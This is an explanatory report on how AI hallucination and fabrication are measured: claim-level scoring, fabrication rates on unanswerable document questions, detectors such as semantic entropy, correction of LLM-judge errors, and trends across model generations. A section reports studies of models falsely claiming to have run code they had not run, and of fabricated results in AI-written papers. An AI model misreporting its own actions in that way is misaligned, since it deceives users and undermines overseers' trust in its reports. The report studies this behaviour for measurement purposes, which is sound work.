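The measured error rate depends on how an answer is split into claims. Asked about Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o gave a title, a university and a year, and only the university was right. A test that marks the whole answer as right or wrong would give an error rate of 100%, while one that marks each of the three claims would give 67%. If the program that splits the text also extracted the true claim that Kalai has a PhD, the rate would fall to 50%.

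Precision alone favours short answers. A biography consisting of one true sentence gets 100%. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, in which a language model splits the text and then runs web searches to check each claim. They combined precision with a target number of supported claims, K:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 64, an answer consisting of a single true claim scores about 3%. An answer with 64 true claims and 16 false ones has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%, so it scores 89%. This ranking suits a reader who wants detail, but the higher-scoring answer contains 16 false claims. Choosing K means judging how much missing information matters compared with false information.

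Claim-level tests also count dependent errors separately, so if a model names the wrong university and then adds details based on that mistake, one mistake can count as several. An unsupported claim may still be true. Wikipedia and the web contain little about obscure people, so a true but poorly documented detail can count against the model.

Checking every claim takes many model calls and searches, and more efficient methods have followed. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) cites FastFact as one example and argues that no existing benchmark adequately tests long-form knowledge extraction from document collections.

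### Answers based on a supplied document

Faithfulness tests measure whether a model's output agrees with a source it was given. Vectara, which sells document-search software, keeps a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarises the same set of documents, and a specialised classifier checks whether each summary is consistent with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that are classified as inconsistent. Vectara also lists how often each model produced a summary at all, because refusing difficult documents might make a model look more reliable.

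FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, uses longer documents and a wider range of requests. Its judges are language models, which also make mistakes. They first reject any response that doesn't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. Without the first check, a model could score well by writing a single sentence that the document supports.

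Because these tests mark each response as a whole, length affects the rate. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with 10 claims then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and one with 30 claims has a 26% chance. A model that writes shorter summaries can therefore get a lower rate without being more reliable per claim.

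A model can also pass by faithfully repeating an error in its source, such as the wrong thesis title on Microsoft's website.

Newer tests check for fabrication in longer tasks. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs, AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks, and judges compare each finished document with the source material. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. A law firm might treat an invented clause the same way, but the pass rate doesn't separate hallucinations from other failures.

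### Questions about things that don't exist

In all these tests, a person or a program has to work out what the source supports. Roig avoids this problem by creating the facts before the documents. His benchmark, RIKER, fills a database with invented people, companies and transactions, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database contains the answer to every question, so ordinary code can mark the answers without a human or an LLM judge. Leaks of test material are also less of a concern, because the program can generate new documents at any time. DeepSeek-V3.1's overall scores on four separately generated sets of documents were within 1.5 points of one another.

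About one question in ten has no answer in the documents. Some of these are about a person or company that appears nowhere in them. Others are about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which the model does not reply "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. When the person or company doesn't exist, any specific answer must be invented.

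Roig tested 33 models with about 32,000 tokens of documents, and fewer models with 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. These are the fabrication rates for five of the eleven models he tested at all three lengths.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
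| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

As inputs grew longer, the share of invented answers from GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from about one in ten to almost four in five. Its accuracy on questions about a single document also fell, from 93.6% at 32,000 tokens to 47.3% at 200,000, where some of its responses ran on until they reached the length limit. The rise in fabrication was therefore part of a general breakdown on very long inputs, even though the developer advertises the model as able to handle them.

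The two models at the bottom of the table seem to improve with more text, but this may be an effect of small numbers. The 32,000-token test had only about eleven questions without an answer, which each model saw eight times. Roig also ran a larger test with 150 such questions in each of four sets. GLM-4.6 fabricated 9.7% of the time, close to its earlier result, while the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B fell by half to 19.9%. (The paper's text describes these documents as 128,000 tokens long, but its token counts fit 32,000.)

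Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the work with 35 open models and many more questions. The best fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 1.19%. The rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model was above 10% at 200,000. Only 11 of the 35 models could be tested at the longest setting. They did not include GLM-4.5, which had a rate below 2% at 32,000 tokens in the temperature-zero runs, so part of the rise in the best rate may come from losing the best models.

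The follow-up also found that setting the temperature to zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures. Changing the hardware made little difference except for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had a fabrication rate of 14.4% on AMD servers and between 6.4% and 8.4% on Nvidia servers at the same document length. Roig suspects that the servers had different versions of the software that runs the model. If so, the rate could double without any change to the model.

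A weak model can also have a relatively low fabrication rate. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.2 1B fabricated 32.9% of the time, slightly less than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B at 35.4%. But the small model answered only 7.8% of ordinary single-document questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the large one. Readers therefore need both kinds of result, which RIKER reports. Roig expects a system that fails on the simpler synthetic documents to fail on real ones too, but he doesn't claim that success on invented leases guarantees success on real ones.

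Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, extend the idea beyond documents. Their 3,000 questions are divided equally among invented things, events after the models' training data ends, values missing from a supplied document, and true but very obscure facts. Each response counts as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. This test comes closer than SimpleQA to measuring confident fabrication because it separates hedged answers from unqualified ones.

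One of its measures, hallucination resistance, is 1 minus the share of valid responses that are wrong and unhedged. Another, restraint, is the share of valid responses that are abstentions or hedges. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on both, while a model that correctly answered an obscure question without hedging would lower its restraint score. A third measure compares stated confidence with accuracy on the unhedged answers. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, although nearly all of them could find an answer that was in the supplied document. Şenol and colleagues excluded responses that used reasoning tokens, the hidden working that many current models produce before they answer, so the results may not apply to models in reasoning mode.

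### Claims to have run code

A model can also fabricate an account of its own actions. If a user asks it to test a program, it may say it ran the code and report an output, even though it has no tool for running code. Comparing the output with an answer key might not reveal the fabrication, because the model can sometimes predict the output correctly. Evaluators therefore need to check the record of what the model did, and if it had no tool for running code, any claim to have run it is false.

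Ordinary test prompts can fail to reveal this behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, saw no sign of it when they tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, with their own prompts. But a much larger automated search had already found prompts that make the model claim to have run code it had not run.

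Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran that search for *WeirdChat*, a public catalogue of unexpected behaviour in six open models. One of their two methods uses access to a model's internals to change a prompt step by step until the model produces the behaviour. The other generates many prompts and tests them. A second language model then judges each response by working through a list of yes/no questions.

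If the judge's instructions have a gap, a search like this tends to find responses that satisfy the wording without showing the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the responses the search found, and an AI agent revised the instructions until the judge consistently agreed with the labels. They then sampled many new responses to each successful prompt to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Across the catalogue, the estimates range from about 1% of responses to nearly all.

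These rates apply only to prompts that the search selected because they produce false claims. They don't measure how often a programmer would encounter a false claim of this kind in normal work. Estimating that would require a representative sample of real requests, but a sample small enough to be practical could easily miss a rare trigger. A popular model receives so many requests that some users may still hit that trigger.

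Kane and colleagues tried to detect the tendency without finding a prompt that triggers it. They trained a small random subset of the model's adjustable parameters on examples of an assistant falsely claiming to have run code. They reasoned that a model that already has the tendency should need less training to learn it. When they trained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by training all of them. Two behaviours that the earlier search had failed to find in this model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at 0%. The method requires examples of the behaviour in advance, and nobody has yet established how often it raises false alarms.

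*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies claim-level scoring to fabricated results in research papers written by AI systems. The system extracts each numerical result and figure label from a paper, and a coding agent checks it by reading and running the accompanying code. Each claim gets one of six verdicts, which cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable results. The paper treats any mismatch between the described method and the code as fabrication, so an honest programming mistake could count too. The score also depends on how many numbers a paper reports because it is a percentage of claims, and a single invented headline figure could do more damage than ten wrong entries in a table.

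### What each rate is a share of

Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 32 wrongly, and declines the other 8. It is wrong on 3.2% of all questions, but its hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it is 80%, because it gave a false answer to 32 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. The 3.2% is more useful for predicting how many false answers the model will give to similar questions. The 80% suggests that it will give more false answers to harder questions, because it will more often lack the answer and will usually make one up.

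Published rates for real models usually differ in the task measured as well as the denominator. The last column of the table lists a way to lower each rate without adding to the model's knowledge.

| Test | What counts as an error | Divided by | How to lower the rate without more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, overall error rate | Incorrect answer | All questions | Abstain more often |
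| SimpleQA, errors among attempts | Incorrect answer | Questions attempted | Attempt only the easiest questions |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Incorrect answer | Questions not answered correctly, including partial answers and abstentions | Abstain more often |
| FActScore, unsupported share | Unsupported claim | All claims in the responses | Make fewer and safer claims |
| Vectara leaderboard | Summary inconsistent with its document | Summaries produced | Write shorter summaries |
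| FACTS Grounding, failure rate | Response that is unsupported or doesn't address the request | All responses | Stay close to the document's wording |
| RIKER, fabrication rate | Specific answer where none exists | Questions with no answer in the documents | Reply "Unknown" more often |
| Şenol and colleagues, unqualified errors | Wrong answer with no hedge | All valid responses to questions chosen to be beyond the model's knowledge | Hedge or abstain more often |
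| FabScore, fabricated share | Result that the code doesn't support | Claims extracted from the paper | Report more easily reproduced numbers |
| WeirdChat, rate for one prompt | Response that shows the behaviour | Repeated responses to a prompt that the search selected | Train on the published prompts |

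## How well do detectors and automatic judges recognise a fabrication?

The tests described so far rely on an answer key, a source document or a question that has no answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure dissertation usually has none of these. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of hallucination in the model's own behaviour, such as whether it gives the same answer twice. A hallucination detector is a program that turns such a sign into a score. LLM judges, by contrast, usually grade answers against a key or a source, and their mistakes distort the reported hallucination rates in many tests.

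The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same prompt. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) samples several answers and measures how well they agree. This is difficult because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.

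Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialised classifier decides. The detector then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the version that needs only the answers themselves, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as:

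H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Kalai's dissertation ten times. Six answers give a title about boosting, three give one about algebraic methods and one gives a title about playing games. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten different titles would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30, and ten titles with the same meaning would give 0. *HalluScan* divides by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39. The calculation never uses the real title, so if all ten answers had given the boosting title, the score would be 0 even though the answer was wrong.

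Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The method can fail when it groups answers too strictly. For example, one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the detector treated these as different answers.

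Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can both be true and mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method. It sorts 25 fresh responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across those three groups. The entropy is zero whether all the responses support the claim or all contradict it, so interpreting the score also requires knowing which group the responses fall into.

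Farquhar and colleagues target "confabulations", which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that no rephrasing corrects, so the two meanings overlap only partly. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes the wrong one, which Kim and colleagues would call a semantic illusion. Three different wrong answers to a question about a dissertation's title could be confabulations in both senses.

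*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the extent of this problem on answers to which a model had assigned a probability of at least 0.95. Among these answers, agreement between samples barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

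Results on more ordinary mixtures of answers vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for its best approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.825 in its best run. The gap needs independent confirmation because the detector's developers chose the benchmark, but it suggests that semantic entropy's score of 0.790 may not hold on other benchmarks.

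### Stated confidence and internal signals

Asking a model how sure it is requires only one answer from it. Kim and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100% on about 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,300 from SimpleQA. Models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers and gave confidence near zero almost only when they declined to answer, so the number added little to what the text already showed. A related method, P(True), shows the model its answer beside some alternatives and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. It improved with model size, so it may work better on today's larger models.

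A model's token probabilities can be more informative than its stated confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* also measured the entropy of the model's final layer, which reflects how the small remaining probability is spread over other tokens. On the same highly confident answers, this entropy gave an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. That is still weak detection, because for both models more than a quarter of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer are ranked in the wrong order.

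Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the activations at the end of the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse on questions from a dataset it hadn't been trained on, which is a serious weakness in a detector meant for new questions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later probes that predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which takes less computation than sampling ten, and others that work on long texts. Probes need access to the activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally give to outsiders, so most independent evidence comes from open models.

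### How word overlap inflated detector scores

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong. Many used ROUGE, a measure designed to score summaries by counting the words they share with a reference text. ROUGE-L, the common version for short answers, takes the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divides it by the length of each text, and combines the two fractions. Researchers usually labelled an answer a hallucination if it scored below 0.3.

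Scoring answers by word overlap with a reference can mislabel both correct and wrong answers. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares only one of its six words with the reference, so it scores 0.29 and is labelled a hallucination. If the reference is "Carnegie Mellon University", the wrong answer "Harvard University" scores 0.4 and passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this method with human grading. Three people graded each of 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from Google searches. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random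 sample.

They then graded six detectors both ways. The table shows the AUROCs of four of them, averaged over three sets of questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore and eRank are based on patterns in its internal activations.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, LLM judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
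| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Perplexity with Mistral had the largest fall on a single dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as 45.9%, which is the fall divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. With Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better under the LLM judge, so the inflation wasn't universal.

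Answer length explains much of it. ROUGE scored nearly every Mistral answer of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether or not it was true. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was above 0.8 for both models. A detector that mostly measures length will look good if the grading also penalises length. When the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

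Answer length is also a real clue, because wrong answers tended to be longer even when the LLM judge graded them. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, a baseline that a new detector should at least beat. Semantic entropy scored only somewhat higher, at 0.773 and 0.732, even though it has to compare the meaning of every answer.

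The corrected scores still have a problem because the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, even though the LLM judge had a separate grade for them. A detector could therefore gain credit for flagging "I don't know".

### Which wrong answers do detectors catch?

This mixing of errors and abstentions is common. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text that had "hallucination" in their titles and were published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted inconsistent output. Of the 14 papers that reached the audit's later stages and concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, 10 had not tested whether rewording the question was enough.

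Kim and colleagues asked 24 first authors what mattered most in classifying hallucinations, and 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it. The sample is small, but the respondents answered before seeing Kim and colleagues' classification, so it can't have influenced them.

Kim and colleagues used that distinction to classify errors by asking each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for the randomness of the output. If the model gave the right answer at least once, they classed the error as a semantic illusion. If it never did but expressed doubt at least once, they classed the error as expressed uncertainty. They classed the rest as confabulations.

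A fair paraphrase must not hint at the right answer. Kim and colleagues checked the AI-written paraphrases for hints and found that, on average, the paraphrases hardly changed the probability of the right answer. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

Ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels, but more paraphrases could change them. The Llama model answered the typical semantic illusion correctly for only 13% of the wordings. If each wording had an independent 13% chance, ten wordings would all fail about a quarter of the time, and the question would look like a confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach.

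They used these labels to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods saw only the original question. The table shows the average results for the seven uncertainty-based detectors. In the second setting, the labelling included one extra instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Label | Share of wrong answers | Missed by detectors | Share, with extra instruction | Missed, with extra instruction |
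|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

In both settings the detectors were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, to which they also gave the highest average scores. A detector that flags "I'm not sure, but it may be Harvard" but not a plain "Harvard" misses the error the reader most needs it to catch. A single overall score doesn't show this difference. Given the shares and miss rates in the last two columns, the detectors would catch 65% of all wrong answers but only about half of the confabulations.

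This result is less clear than it looks because the labels describe questions, not individual answers. The extra instruction alone moved about 30% of the wrong answers from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, so many of the "uncertain" answers that the detectors flagged may have looked completely confident to a reader. Flagging those answers is useful. The detectors seem to miss most often the small remainder, where the model doesn't express doubt even when invited to.

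The seven detectors also differed greatly. Their 50.4% miss rate for confabulations has a standard deviation of 33.5 points. Without the extra instruction, the detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. Miss rates don't show how many correct answers a detector flagged by mistake.

The evidence on correcting errors is stronger. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they acted on, but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. This pattern held for both models and both sets of labels. It fits the idea that rewording can recover a fact only if the model has it.

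The best signal also depended on the type of error. Detectors that relied on expressions of doubt in the text were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding confabulations. Detectors that used internal activations were the best at finding confabulations, which fits the claim in *The Alignment Paradox* that a trace of uncertainty can remain inside the model when its answers show none. But each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

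Both models are open and small by 2026 standards, and they answered short factual questions without a search tool. Kim and colleagues checked whether the labels were stable on three more open models, but didn't test how well the detectors performed on them. A larger model may know more, express doubt more often and make a different mix of errors. The study is good evidence that researchers should report the three labels separately, but its percentages don't apply to current commercial chatbots.

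### Checking a judge against people

LLM judges have an easier task than detectors because they can usually see the right answer or the source, but they still make mistakes. To validate a judge, researchers compare its grades with human grades for a sample of answers and calculate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Overall agreement is a poor substitute because, if 3% of answers are hallucinated, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 97% of the time.

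Sensitivity and specificity vary greatly between tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the known types of defect. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but that is very little evidence of how many there were.

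The human labels used to validate a judge can also be biased. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. The labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have drawn them towards agreeing with it. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so its estimate of the overall rate was only 4 points too low. A judge can therefore estimate a rate fairly well and still be unreliable on individual answers.

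Choosing another judge can also change the result. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies score the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. They agreed even less, at 0.23, when counting specific details by an explicit rule, and their stated confidence didn't identify the more dependable scores. Judges of hallucination may agree more because grading against an answer key is a narrower task, but a precise instruction doesn't guarantee agreement.

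### Correcting a low rate

When hallucinations are rare, even a small share of false alarms can make up much of the reported rate. Let π be the true hallucination rate, p the rate that the judge reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags real hallucinations and some sound answers:

p = Se · π + (1 − Sp) · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

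π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reports a rate of 6%. Then:

π = (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

In a test of 10,000 answers, about 345 would be hallucinated. The judge would flag about 310 of them, plus about 290 of the 9,655 sound answers. Nearly half of its 600 flags would be false alarms.

This judge would report a rate of 3% for a model that never hallucinated. It would also understate progress. If a new model halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 4.7% to 3.9%. When the true rate is above about 23%, the judge reports too low a rate, because the hallucinations it misses outnumber its false alarms.

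The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example, a specificity of 95% would give a true rate of 1.2%, and a specificity of 99% would give 5.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. Suppose people label 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, the judge classifies 90 of the hallucinated and 97 of the sound answers correctly, and the test itself is very large. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 6.5%, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 sound answers and the same specificity, it narrows to between about 2.1% and 4.6%.

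Extra labels should therefore go mainly to sound answers, which cause most of the uncertainty when the hallucination rate is low. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives eight or nine sound answers for every hallucinated one in this example. Too few labels can make the correction meaningless. In the study of recommendations, one of the judge's error rates for films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

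If people have to label so many answers, researchers could use those labels to estimate the hallucination rate directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The judge in the worked example doesn't meet it either. At a true rate of 3.4%, human grading of a random sample would give a slightly more precise estimate. The judge becomes worthwhile if researchers can reuse its labelled sample for many tests.

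Reusing the correction on a new test assumes that the judge is as good at recognising hallucinations there as it was on the old test, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. The share of hallucinations can differ between the tests. Judge invariance may well fail when researchers compare old and new models. If a new model no longer makes obvious mistakes, its remaining hallucinations will be harder to spot, and a judge validated on the old model will miss more of them. The reported rate would then fall further than the true one, so researchers need to validate the judge again on the new model's answers.

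## Is fabrication declining from one generation of models to the next?

A judge validated on old models may miss more of a new model's errors, so a falling hallucination rate doesn't by itself prove progress. Invented academic references are a better test than most, because anyone can look up whether a cited work exists. The best models of autumn 2026 invent references far less often than earlier models did. Progress on obscure facts and non-existent software is much less even, and the number of invented references in published papers was still rising in early 2026.

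### Fifty findings tested again

The broadest evidence of progress comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford University study that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2026 and include small and large models, with both open and closed weights. Many of the findings concern behaviour other than fabrication, such as flattery, cultural bias and weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

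For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on their models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

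| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricated citations, miscounted letters, facts missed in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Hallucinations in niche domains, invented package names, the reversal curse |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | LLM judges' preference for their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

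In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou repeated the test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever invented citations, but some other recent models still made them up.

This is roughly what one would expect from Kalai and Vempala's theorem, since most references appear more than once in the training data. Niche facts and package names are different, and the findings about them only weakened. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that hallucination in general has disappeared.

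An effect can also be labeled "expired" without having fallen to zero. If the original rate was 55%, a trend line at 11% would be low enough for the label, and individual models could still show a strong effect. Some fading is likely in any study of this design. Papers become widely cited partly because the effect is striking in the models of the day, and developers can train on prompts that have become famous. A model trained on those prompts might pass Walters and Wilder's test and still invent references when someone asks in another way.

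Queen and Zou published the work on their own website on 2 November 2026, without peer review. In a commentary published the next day, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argues that months of review would probably have made the results stale. He reads their charts as showing that frontier models are at or near zero for fake citations. He has a point about timing, but reviewers would normally question choices such as the one-fifth threshold, and nobody outside the project has yet done so in public.

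According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of *Nature*'s report on the study, the findings that faded did so at very different speeds. Models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about six weeks after researchers described the behaviour, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Queen told *Nature* that users shouldn't have overly fixed ideas about what these systems can do. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who works on medical AI, noted that scientific papers have contained more invented references since 2023. He thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

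### A less favourable test of citations

Another large test of invented citations gave much worse results only nine months earlier. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* describes GhostCite, a study from Nankai and Tsinghua universities. The researchers had 13 models produce 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science and checked whether each work existed. The share of fake citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%.

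GPT-5 and Claude 4 are a generation or more behind the two models that did well in Queen and Zou's test, so both results could be right. But the tests also differ. GhostCite demanded citations in narrow fields and for particular years, while a literature review lets a model choose famous papers. The fake share in GhostCite rose to almost 99% for works dated 2025, many of which are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Running the GhostCite prompts on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than easier requests.

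### AA-Omniscience from November 2025 to November 2026

AA-Omniscience tracks one form of fabrication over a longer period: wrong answers to hard factual questions without a search tool. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Any two of the percentage correct, the index and the hallucination rate are enough to calculate the third. Asterisks mark values calculated this way, and small mismatches come from rounding.

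| Date and version | Model | Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers to all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 49%* | 31%* |
| Nov 2025, v1 | Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39%* |
| Nov 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 88% | 41%* |
| Dec 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 12* | 54% | 91% | 42%* |
| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59%* | 11% | 5%* |
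| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 69%* | 22%* |

Most of the November 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table omits GPT-5.1 because the article's figures for it, 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, would put its index at about −10, yet the article places it above zero. Those figures also match the ones Jackson and colleagues published for GPT-5. The hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Flash comes from TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash er smart*, and its accuracy from Artificial Analysis's March 2026 leaderboard. That leaderboard also listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, which is almost certainly missing data, given its results in November.

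Scores on the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and they are harder on average. Easier questions therefore can't explain the rise in the top score from 13 to 54.

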